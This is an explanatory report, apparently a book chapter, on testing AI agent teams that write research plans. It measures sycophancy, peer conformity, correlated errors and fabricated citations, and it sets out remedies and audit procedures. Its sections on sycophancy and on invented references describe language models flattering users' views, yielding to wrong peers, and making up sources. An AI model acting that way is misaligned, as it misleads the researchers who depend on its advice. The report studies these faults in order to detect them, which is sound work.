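The gap in originality was wider in a direct count of papers on continual learning, in which a model learns new tasks without forgetting old ones. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a measure or a problem, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. The human papers also proposed a solution that beat the best existing one far more often (76% to 11%). But all of the human papers had been accepted by leading conferences, which favour new methods that work, so ordinary human research would probably have had a smaller lead.

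## Measuring sycophancy and groupthink

Swanson complained that the Virtual Lab's agents agreed with each other too readily. This matters because a laboratory head may read five agents' approval of a plan as five separate endorsements. The agents may have agreed because the evidence was good, but they may also have agreed because of sycophancy, peer conformity or correlated errors. Sycophancy means agreeing with the user, or flattering the user's view, against the evidence. Peer conformity means that an agent changes its answer to match other agents without new evidence. Correlated errors are mistakes that several agents share, often because they run on the same model, and they can exist before the agents exchange any messages.

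If every agent backs the T-cell hypothesis in the mouse project, the transcript may look the same in all three cases. Each explanation therefore needs its own test:

| Explanation | Test | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Reverse the hypothesis that the user favours | The plan changes with the user's opinion |
| Peer conformity | Record private answers before and after discussion | Agents move to a colleague's answer but would not have moved alone |
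| Correlated errors | Collect separate answers to problems with known solutions | Agents fail on the same problems |

The explanations can also overlap. Every agent reads the user's prompt, so a hint about the user's favourite hypothesis can produce five matching private answers. These would look like correlated errors until the organiser reversed the hint and the answers changed with it.

### Following the user

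For the mouse project, the organiser would submit the same file three times: once with "I'm fairly sure the drug works through T cells" added to the prompt, once with "I'm fairly sure the drug kills tumour cells directly", and once with no opinion. It is reasonable for a model to change its answer because of a new argument, so the test keeps the facts constant and varies only the user's stance. *SWAY* (2026) uses this principle to measure sycophancy in language models.

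A simple sycophancy score is the share of plans that test the T-cell hypothesis first when the user favours it, minus the share that do so when the user favours direct killing. If the counts are 16 of 20 and 7 of 20, the score is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. Comparing both shares with the neutral version shows which preference changed the plans more. If 15 of 20 neutral plans also test the T-cell hypothesis first, the team already leaned that way, and nearly all of the shift (0.40 of the 0.45) appeared when the user favoured direct killing.

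Recording which hypothesis a plan tests first can miss subtler flattery. A plan might test the user's favoured hypothesis first but leave out the experiment in mice without T cells, which could prove it wrong. Reviewers who don't know the user's opinion should check whether each plan gives the favoured hypothesis a fair chance to fail. Human teams should receive the same three prompts, because consultants also have reasons to please a client.

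Most of the evidence on sycophancy comes from single models answering questions with known answers. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added misleading user suggestions to exercises, and every model configuration did worse. Choosing a model that reasons well is not enough to prevent this, because some of the best performers, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, were highly vulnerable when the suggestion came with a plausible justification copied from another model's mistake. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) warns that a researcher's stated expectation could influence an agent's analysis in the same way. There seem to be no published tests of sycophancy in the research plans of agent teams.

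### Following the group

To test for conformity, the organiser privately asks each agent, before and after the team talks, which experiment it would run first. The organiser can also add a scripted agent that poses as a colleague and confidently defends a mistake, such as using one solvent control group for both groups of mice.

The test needs a control in which agents reconsider without seeing anyone else's answer. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five agents running on GPT-4o and studied 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed. When asked to reconsider alone, agents changed 37% of their answers. In the cases where an agent kept its answer, it switched to a colleague's answer 29.3% of the time when shown only what the others had chosen. Agents reconsidering alone changed 12% of their answers when running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash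 and 74% on Qwen3-Plus, so a study without this control could easily mistake indecision for conformity.

Of the 960 switches to a colleague's answer, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

Whether discussion helps overall depends on how many answers were right at the start. Suppose agents begin with 70% right, abandon 12% of their right answers and correct 20% of their wrong ones:

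gain = 0.30 × 0.20 = 6.0 points

loss = 0.70 × 0.12 = 8.4 points

Accuracy fell by 2.4 points to 67.6%. The agents corrected a larger share of their wrong answers than they abandoned of their right ones, but they had started with more right answers than wrong ones. To break even, they would have had to correct 28% of the wrong answers. If they had started with 90% right and still abandoned 12% of those, even correcting every wrong answer would not have made up for the loss.

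*HCP-MAD* (2026) reports a real case of this on MMLU. In a standard debate, 14.85% of all answers went from right to wrong and 6.11% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell from 81.7% to 72.9%, even though the agents corrected a third of their wrong answers and abandoned only 18% of their right ones. However, the paper promotes a rival form of debate, and other studies find smaller effects. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time after agents read each other's reasoning, the same as when they reconsidered alone, but reading the reasoning took 57% more tokens.

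Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured how often scripted colleagues could talk a model out of a right answer. They tested 23 models with downloadable weights. The table gives the percentage of right answers that models abandoned for the colleagues' wrong one:

| Colleagues | MMLU (general knowledge) | GPQA (graduate science) | SimpleQA (short facts) |
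|---|---|---|---|
| One, wrong | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Four, all wrong | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| Four, all wrong and certain | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| Four, all wrong, with a brief reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

The colleagues were less persuasive when they expressed certainty and slightly more persuasive when they gave a one-line reason. A planted colleague should therefore give a plausible reason as well as sound confident. Some of the answers that models abandoned were lucky guesses. But models that had defended a GPQA answer against one wrong colleague still gave in to four wrong colleagues 34% of the time.

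Models conformed most on subjects where they were least accurate. Hussain and Nielbo attribute this to the models having no independent way to check the answer. This is worrying for research planning, where nobody can look up the best experiment. The organiser should also plant a colleague who is right, because an agent that never changes its mind would pass the test with a wrong colleague but be useless in a discussion.

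Evidence from live debates is mixed. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested teams built from Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. When the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right, teams of three without a judge failed to agree on the right answer in 27% to 52% of cases. These failures include debates that ended in disagreement, even if the majority was right. According to the paper's summary, sycophancy makes debate less accurate than a single agent, but all four three-agent teams beat their best single model on MMLU-Pro by 2.3 to 6.5 points, though they also used more computation.

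Smaller models in larger teams did worse. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each in a debating team of ten copies of the same model. Agents adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time. Debating used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as having each agent correct its own answer alone, and accuracy was equal or lower.

Agents often settle on a new answer before they write any reasoning. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) made agents answer immediately after reading their colleagues' messages, with no chance to reason in writing first. Of the agents that went on to change their answers, 49% to 65%, depending on the model, already gave the new answer at that point. When agents reconsidered without colleagues, the figure was 13% to 35%. Much of the reasoning that agents write afterward may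 therefore justify a decision they have already made.

### Agreement before anyone speaks

Agents that never communicate can still make the same mistakes. To measure this, the organiser could give each agent the same 40 plans with planted flaws and record which flaws it misses. Suppose two agents each miss 10 of the 40. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both miss the same flaw about 2.5 times. If they actually share seven misses, the correlation between their errors is:

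r = (7/40 − 0.25 × 0.25) / (0.25 × 0.75) = 0.6

For n agents with an average correlation r between them, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the effective number of independent opinions:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five agents with a pairwise correlation of r = 0.6 provide the equivalent of 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5 independent opinions. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent opinions can never exceed 1/r, or about 1.7.

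Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

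Across Kohli's three sets of questions, samples of ten human judgements were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent opinions, so people also share errors, though less than models do. This comparison somewhat favours people because other people's judgements defined the right answer.

Correlated errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but when models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

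Discussion can then remove the agents' remaining independence. Batra and colleagues ran twelve rounds of debate among three copies of a model and examined the questions on which the copies had disagreed at first. The effective number of independent opinions was only 1.02 to 1.07 after the debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when the copies reconsidered separately. An organiser should therefore calculate this number for both the private first answers and the final ones. If it is already low in the first answers, changing the rules of discussion will not fix the problem.

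### Facts that only one member knows

Even agents that start with different information may not share it. Psychologists study this with the hidden-profile task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Each group member gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The shared facts favour a poor option, and the best one becomes clear only if the members pool what they know.

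*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turns this task into HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 problems. In one of them, four agents choose whether to take refuge on a hill, in a town or in a city. They all know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to the hill and that the other two places have shelter or supplies. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to the city, another that a dam is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the town, and the fourth that a fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the hill is the right choice.

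Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Part of this gap comes from how Li and colleagues built the benchmark. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the problems, and the researchers kept only those it usually solved when given all the facts and rarely solved when given just some. But they selected the problems before any discussion took place, so the selection doesn't explain why discussion helped so little.

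The researchers also gave three of the problems to human groups:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 teams | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on the full benchmark, closed 59% of its gap, so a poor result for one model does not mean that all agent teams will do poorly. Newer models may also do better.

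The agents could use the facts once someone mentioned them. On 18 of the problems, changing how they shared information made a large difference:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and objections, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent first discloses everything | 92.6% | 98.2% |

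The improvements may be smaller elsewhere, because Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55% with ordinary discussion on the full benchmark. In the exchange procedure, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option could be wrong. The procedure seems more practical for research planning than full disclosure, since an agent that has read 200 papers can't repeat them all.

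In a hidden-profile test for planners, a team of agents might have to choose between three strains of mouse. They all get a file that makes strain A look cheapest and strain C hard to obtain. For the test to work, each agent must also know something the others don't. One has read that the drug doesn't bind its target in strain A, another that the colony of strain B has an infection, and a third that a supplier has strain C in stock. The team should choose strain C.

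### How human groups behave

Human groups are not a high standard for independent judgment. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group give an obviously wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that participants went along with the group about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. In the paper's own experiments, 12 models adopted the wrong answer of seven unanimous peers 13.3% of the time. This lower rate doesn't show that models are more independent than people, because the models' tasks included science questions and logic puzzles as well as lines.

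Stasser and Titus's finding has held up well. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups spent much more time on facts that everyone had than on private ones. These groups were also less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

Groupthink is a less well-supported idea. The psychologist Irving Janis made the term famous in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), a study of failed foreign-policy decisions. He argued that members of close-knit groups can value unanimity so much that they suppress doubts and stop considering alternatives. Critics object that Janis explained known failures in hindsight, and that experiments inconsistently support the claim that close-knit groups are most at risk. Some of the symptoms also appear in groups that decide well.

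Agents have no friendships or careers to protect, so Janis's explanation would not apply to them even if it were right about people. It is safer to use "groupthink" only to describe a discussion in which the group settles early on one view and does not examine dissent or alternatives. An organiser can measure this by recording when a majority first forms, how many alternatives the team considers afterwards, and how many objections it answers. Early agreement is not a fault if the evidence is clear, so the organiser should include problems where the obvious first choice is wrong.

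*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats with chats between three agents built on small Qwen3 and OpenAI models. Both kinds of group worked on a puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. The human groups ended up below their best member's initial score more often (48% of cases, compared with 22% to 41% for the agent groups). But the agents followed majorities more, mentioned fewer ideas that only one member had, and settled on an answer earlier.

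In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 of the human discussions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents, each starting from one participant's first answer. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, people reached full agreement 51% of the time, compared with 85% for agents in ordinary chat mode and 96% for agents in reasoning mode.

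When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another, agreement fell from 87% to 31% in chat mode, but only from 100% to 91% in reasoning mode. The chat agents therefore agreed mainly because they read each other's answers, while the reasoning agents would mostly have agreed anyway. The reasoning agents were usually right on this well-known puzzle, but on a reworded version their groups agreed 99% of the time, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

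### Remedies and their costs

The simplest protection against sycophancy is to withhold the user's opinion until the team has written its first plan. This can also deprive the team of useful information, because a scientist's hunch may rest on years of unpublished experience. The user can supply that experience as facts, such as "two earlier attempts with this strain failed", without naming a favourite hypothesis.

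**Private first answers** add one model call per agent, which is a third more calls for a team of five that makes 15 in a meeting. They don't prevent conformity, since the agents in most of these experiments answered privately first and still gave in. They are mainly useful as a record. Batra and colleagues found that debate was at most 1.2 points more accurate than a vote on the first answers, while unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than when agents reconsidered alone. A final plan should therefore include the number of agents that favoured it before the discussion.

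Telling agents to resist pressure can also make them reject valid corrections. On MMLU, the strongest such instruction that Hussain and Nielbo tested helped models keep 7.9 points more of their right answers when colleagues were wrong, but it lowered the rate at which they accepted corrections by 15.3 points when colleagues were right. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that promising agents a reward for correct answers did not significantly reduce switches from right to wrong answers, and sometimes increased them.

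Step-by-step reasoning was better, but only on subjects where a model could work out the answer for itself, such as mathematics and physics. There it helped models both keep right answers (by 7.2 points) and accept corrections (by 9.6 points). It did neither on subjects that depend on recall. Reasoning also took up to 2,048 tokens per answer instead of one. It may make agents more alike, too. In Kohli's study, the number of effective opinions among nine models fell from 2.2 to 1.9 when they reasoned step by step.

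**Different models** require access to several companies' systems, and some members will be weaker than the best model available. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best debate between different small models was 3.3 points less accurate than its strongest member alone. Tak and colleagues found that mixing models raised the average member's score by providing more varied first answers, but also made groups more likely to lose the best of those answers. Choosing models from different developers is a poor substitute for measuring their errors directly, since Kohli's most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) recommends choosing panel members by both their accuracy and how much their errors overlap. Measuring these requires a set of problems with known answers, which is expensive to build for research planning.

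Mixed teams should also hide which company made each agent. The models that Soffer and colleagues tested followed a wrong majority 16.4% of the time when it supposedly came from their own model family, and 6.9% of the time when it supposedly came from another.

**An appointed dissenter** is easy to add but can badly hurt a team that works well. On three HiddenBench problems, making one of four agents adversarial raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. The effect also depends on what the dissenter argues. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiments, one correct dissenter reduced conformity by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16 points on SimpleQA. A devil's advocate who offered a second wrong answer had no clear benefit and made models less willing to accept corrections.

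The Virtual Lab assigns one agent to be a critic, but the critic runs on the same model as the other agents and will probably miss many of the same flaws. A laboratory could give the critic evidence that the other agents lack, such as a simulation of the planned analysis or records of the laboratory's failed experiments, so that it can disagree because of what it finds and not only because it was told to.

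## Checking the citations

A research plan relies on other people's papers for most of its facts, such as the dose and the strain of mouse, and for the belief that nobody has run the experiment before. A laboratory that relies on a bad reference may discover the problem only after it has bought the animals. Agreement among agents offers little protection, because it is possible that none of them has opened the paper.

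### Five faults

Suppose that the plan for the mouse project sets a dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and cites a paper for it. The citation can go wrong in several ways:

| Fault | In the mouse project | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | The paper does not exist | Search databases, then search by hand |
| Wrong details | The paper exists, but the plan gives the wrong authors or year | Compare the reference with the database record |
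| Unsupported citation | The paper tested 5 milligrams, not 50 | Read the paper |
| Retracted work | The journal has withdrawn the paper | Look for a retraction notice |
| Missing work | Another paper, which the plan omits, reports that 50 milligrams kills this strain | Search without using the plan's reference list |

An unsupported dose can kill the animals, so it is a more serious problem than a wrong year in a citation, which wastes a few minutes. A dose with a fabricated citation may still be right, since a model may have learned it in training and then invented a source, but the laboratory has no reason to trust it.

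Researchers classify these faults differently. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates works that do not exist from real works with wrong details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, counts a reference as hallucinated if its title and venue are real but every author is wrong. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, look only for titles that do not exist. The rates in these papers are therefore not directly comparable, and the organisers of a trial should write down their own rule before checking any citations.

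Invented references are hard to spot by eye. Early research reviewed in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that they often combine real authors with fictitious titles. When Zhao and colleagues could match the names on an invented reference to real people, those people had published 68.8% more papers than those named on comparable genuine ones, so a well-known name is not evidence that a reference is real.

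### The procedure

The checker first extracts each reference and the sentence that relies on it. Both are needed later to judge whether the source supports the plan.

The next step is to look up each reference in Crossref (a registry of DOIs, the permanent identifiers for publications), OpenAlex (an open catalogue of research) or PubMed (a database of biomedical papers). Searching by DOI is quickest, but a working DOI may lead to a different paper. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises earlier research in which only 16–20% of the DOIs given for real works were accurate. In another early study, 18% of fabricated citations included a link, compared with 5% of real ones.

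The checker compares each citation's title, authors and year with the database record. Small differences in spelling don't matter, and the year can differ because a paper may appear first as a preprint and later in a journal. Crossref and PubMed also record retractions, so the checker can look for those at the same time.

A person then searches by hand for any reference missing from the databases, in places such as library catalogues, university thesis collections, and the contents page of the cited journal issue. If the cited pages belong to another article, the reference is probably fabricated. If the search doesn't establish whether the reference is real, the person should record it as unresolved.

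Finally, a reader who knows the field judges whether the source supports the sentence that cites it. The reader needs the full text, because an abstract often leaves out details such as the dose. The reader should not know whether people or agents wrote the plan. A second reader can judge some of the same citations so that the organisers can calculate kappa, which measures how much the two readers agree beyond chance.

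This procedure cannot find missing works, because it starts from the plan's own reference list. Before anyone reads the plans, outside specialists should list the papers that a sound plan must take into account. Models may be especially prone to miss obscure papers, and one of these could be the only report of a lethal dose. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* also describes a study of 274,000 references that GPT-4o generated from memory. About 90% of the references that existed were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field.

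Software can do much of the early work. *Google Antigravity* (Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues, 2026) announced a Citation Checker that helps scientists verify references. Organisers should test any such tool on a list that mixes real and invented references, for the same reason they plant flaws in plans.

### Why most alarms are false

A lookup usually finds nothing because the database is incomplete or the software misread the title. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as hallucinated after a conservative check by hand. That check may have missed a few invented references, but reporting all 464 as hallucinated would have exaggerated the problem many times over.

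Zhao and colleagues had the same difficulty on a much larger scale. They checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, and their first search matched 95.1%. Most of the false alarms they examined were non-academic sources, such as news articles, or titles that the software had extracted badly. After they excluded the non-academic sources and repaired the titles, 1.54% of references still had no match. That is about four times the share they estimate to be fabricated in recent preprints on arXiv, a server used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists.

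A further search of Google Scholar removed more false alarms but not all of them. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure how often references had no match before chatbots became common and attribute the later increase to language models, without labeling any single reference as fabricated. This is a good way to estimate a rate across millions of references, but a laboratory cannot use it to decide which of its 25 references to delete.

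Books and theses often have no DOI, and a very new preprint may not be in the databases yet. An expert who cites a colleague's thesis could therefore do worse in an automatic check than an agent that cites only well-known papers. The organisers should count a reference as fabricated only if someone who doesn't know which arm the plan came from has searched for it by hand and not found it.

Checking that a cited paper exists is fairly easy, because public catalogues list most papers. But all 25 references in a plan can be real even if the most important one doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Zhao and colleagues consider this kind of error both more common and harder to detect than references to papers that don't exist. Deciding whether a paper supports a claim is partly a matter of judgement. For example, if a plan for a mouse experiment cites a study in which rats received 50 milligrams,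 a specialist has to decide whether the dose carries over to mice.

### How often models invent references

Models that write references from memory invent a large share of them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* describes a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder as the first baseline. They checked 636 references in short literature reviews that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote on 42 topics, and found that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%.

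More recent figures are not clearly better. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* cites a 2026 comparison of 13 models with hallucination rates between 14% and 95%. In *Zero hallucinated citations*, Koellinger and Ugot put 100 research questions to several systems and report that 59% of the papers cited by GPT-5.2 and 62% of those cited by Claude Opus 4.6 were invented. They report that their own product, SciWeave, cited thousands of papers and invented none. They have an interest in that result, but they have released the scripts for repeating the test.

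The questions were different, so the results don't show that GPT-5.2 is worse than GPT-4. Earlier research on economics found that references became less reliable as prompts became more specialised. A low rate on general topics is therefore weak evidence about research plans, which are usually very specialised.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that models still invented references when they could search the web. A model can search, read several pages and still cite a reference that none of them contained. SciWeave's result suggests that a system built around retrieval can do much better, but independent researchers should confirm it.

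All the models named here are older than the best ones now available, and nobody seems to have published data on how often agent teams fabricate citations in research plans. An organiser therefore has to measure this for the team being tested.

### What audits of papers found

Published papers contain far fewer fabricated references than raw model output, because authors still find many references themselves and catch some of the bad ones. Zhao and colleagues estimate that in August 2025, fabricated references made up 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% in PubMed Central (mostly biomedical journal articles), 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN (mainly social science and law). They project 146,932 fabricated references for all of 2025. Most of the affected papers had only a few among many real ones, so a reader who checked two or three references at random would probably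 miss them.

Other audits count papers instead of references. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* news analysis by Naddaf and Quill, estimates that AI may have put invalid references into tens of thousands of works published in 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found that about 300 of 17,842 papers (1.7%) from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 were affected. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

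Peer review catches few invented references. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2025 and had people verify what the software flagged. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses the 100 invented references that remained after this check. They appeared in 53 papers, each of which had been reviewed by three to five people. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions.

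*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a survey in which 77% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly. Authors also overstate their own care. Of the researchers surveyed, 87% said they always verified AI-generated citations, but 42% copied reference entries without checking them. The specialists who score plans in the invented trial would probably behave similarly, so a high score from them is no evidence that the references are sound. Someone else has to be given time to check the citations.

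*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) argues that inserting unverified references to nonexistent works is more than carelessness and is indistinguishable from falsification, a recognised form of scientific misconduct. On that view, the scientist who takes responsibility for an agent team's plan is also responsible for every reference in it.

### How often people get citations wrong

Human experts are not a perfect standard either. According to the blog Vibe Agent Making, between 11% and 41% of citations contained errors before AI, depending on the field and the method of counting, with typical rates of 20–26% in biomedicine. A blog is a weak source for such figures. They also cover citation errors in general, so they are not directly comparable to the rate at which a model invents works.

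People seem to have made up very few of the works they cited. The share of references that Zhao and colleagues could not match was stable until late 2022. When they inspected those references, the causes appeared to be formatting problems and works missing from the main databases. *Testing Our Foundations* could confirm invented references only in the most recent part of its data.

A trial that counted only fabricated citations would almost certainly favour the human teams. Suppose the agents fabricate 1% of their references and another 9% don't support the claims they are cited for, while the human teams fabricate none but misreport 20%. The agents' plans would then rest on better evidence overall, even though fabrication is the more embarrassing fault. The organisers should run every check on both the agents' and the human teams' plans and report each type of fault separately.

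### What a 2% rate means for one plan

Each arm of the invented trial produces 60 plans. If the organisers draw five references at random from each of the agent team's plans, they have 300 to check. If 6 of these are fabricated, the estimated fabrication rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 4.3% by Wilson's method, which suits small percentages.

Two percent sounds low, but a plan has many references. If each of n references has the same probability p of being fabricated, independently of the others, the chance that a plan contains at least one is:

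1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.98^25 ≈ 0.40

The chance is about 20% at one end of the interval and 67% at the other, so a sample of 300 is enough to show that the problem exists, but its size remains quite uncertain.

Fabricated references also probably don't occur independently of one another. The 100 invented references at NeurIPS came from 53 papers, an average of nearly two per affected paper, and one of the computing education papers had seven. At a rate of 2%, the 60 plans would contain about 30 fabricated references among 1,500. These would affect about 24 plans if they occurred independently, but only about 16 if they clustered as they did at NeurIPS. Clustering also means that the interval calculated above is somewhat too narrow.

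Checking a sample of references can be used to compare arms, but it doesn't protect a laboratory that carries out a plan. Before spending money on one, the laboratory should check all 25 references, starting with those that set a dose, a group size or a safety limit. An invented reference is a minor problem in the introduction, but it could justify failing the whole plan if the dose is based on it.

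### How an invented reference gains credit

When one agent in a team invents a reference, the other agents can make it look established. Suppose the immunologist agent made up the paper behind the 50-milligram dose. The pharmacologist agent repeats the reference while working out how much of the drug to order. The critic agent asks whether the mice in that paper were the same age as the laboratory's. The principal investigator agent's summary then cites the paper for "the established dose". Four agents have discussed a paper that does not exist, and a reader could take the critic's question as a sign that someone examined it.

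To trace the reference, the checker searches the transcript for its title, first author and year, and also for the dose, since a later agent may keep the number and drop the source. The checker finds the earliest message that contains any of these, then checks whether the paper appeared before that message in the team's search log or the files the user supplied. If it didn't, the model most likely produced it from memory. All later mentions are repetitions and don't count as further support.

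Something similar happens in published papers. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who works on detecting fabricated papers, received a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited him. Naddaf and Quill report that he did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published.

Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that match no real publication, so a search for one of these titles will still return a result. Their own final check accepted a title if several papers had cited it. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms about old books, but it would also accept an invented title that enough authors had copied. The checker should therefore open the work itself, or at least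 find it on a publisher's or library's site.

### Does a critic reduce fabrication?

Zou told CZ Biohub that the Virtual Lab's critic was "quite essential, and also reduced hallucinations". The article gives no figures for this.

The claim is plausible, because a critic's question might lead an agent to withdraw a doubtful reference. But a critic without search cannot establish whether a paper exists, and it runs on the same model that invented the reference. It could also reduce the number of invented references simply by making the other agents cite less. A test has to count both the genuine and the invented references that the team dropped.

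The test needs four conditions: meetings with a critic or with another specialist in its place, each with and without a tool for looking up papers. If the rate falls only when the team has the tool, the credit belongs to the tool. To detect a fall from 4% to 2% with the error rates used in the invented trial, the usual formula gives the number of references per condition:

n = 2.80² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140

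That is about 46 plans with 25 references each, or more if the fabricated references cluster in certain plans. This is a small experiment for a system that writes a plan in an hour, though people would still have to search by hand for any references missing from the databases.

Google has somewhat better evidence, though not about a critic in particular. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (2026) extends Co-Scientist to running experiments and writing papers. In a double-blind study, 30 experts completed 450 reviews of papers that the system had written from start to finish, and the abstract reports that "reliability modules" reduced hallucination and plagiarism, but not by how much.

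The abstract also doesn't explain how the modules work, so the result isn't evidence for or against Zou's claim about critics. The result is about finished papers rather than research plans, and finished papers can describe work that was never done. It depends on expert reviewers noticing hallucinations, and reviewers at NeurIPS repeatedly missed invented references.

A more direct safeguard is to let agents cite only papers they have looked up. Google Research's *Science One Framework* describes software that reads up to 100 full papers on a topic. It takes every reference in its final paper from a lookup in Semantic Scholar, a large database of research, rather than from the model's memory. This should prevent nearly all fabricated citations, though an agent can still misreport a paper it has retrieved. If the design works as described, the meetings with the lookup tool in the four-way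 test would produce few invented references, whether or not a critic took part.

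## Carrying the plans out

Reviewers who score a written plan have to guess how the experiment would turn out. The strongest test is to carry out both the agents' plans and the human experts' plans. This is expensive, and most of the laboratory results that developers report come from a few proposals that people selected and tried.

### How to run the test

In the hypothetical trial, the organisers could pick 20 of the 60 problems at random and carry out both the agent team's and the human team's plans for each. Because they pick problems rather than individual plans, a hard problem counts against both teams. Nobody may swap a selected plan for a more promising one.

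The people who do the laboratory work shouldn't know who wrote the plan, because a group that distrusts AI might give up on its plans sooner. Two similar laboratories could take one plan each, assigned by coin toss. An intermediary passes their questions to the specialists or the agents and rewrites the answers in one style. A skilled laboratory can also repair a bad plan without telling anyone, so each group logs its changes. A group may replace an unavailable reagent but may not change the central comparison.

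The organisers register what counts as success before the work starts. For most plans, success means a clear answer, not necessarily a positive one. The experiment in mice without T cells, for example, succeeds if it clearly separates the two explanations, regardless of which one the laboratory hoped for. A drug screen instead needs a numerical threshold, such as requiring a drug to halve the survival of cancer cells at no more than a tenth of the concentration that halves the survival of other cells.

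Every drawn plan counts, including those that the laboratory abandons, cannot afford or cannot get permission to run. Leaving them out would favour whichever side wrote more impractical plans.

The result should also include cost. Suppose that an agent team's plan costs $300 and a human team's $8,000, and that 8 of the agents' 20 plans succeed and 10 of the human teams' do. Dividing the total spending by the number of successes gives:

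| Cost of carrying out one plan | Agents, per success | Human teams, per success |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $50,750 | $56,000 |
| $200,000 | $500,750 | $416,000 |

With these numbers, the agents' plans are better value only if carrying one out costs less than about $30,000. Above that, their extra failures waste more money than the cheaper planning saves.

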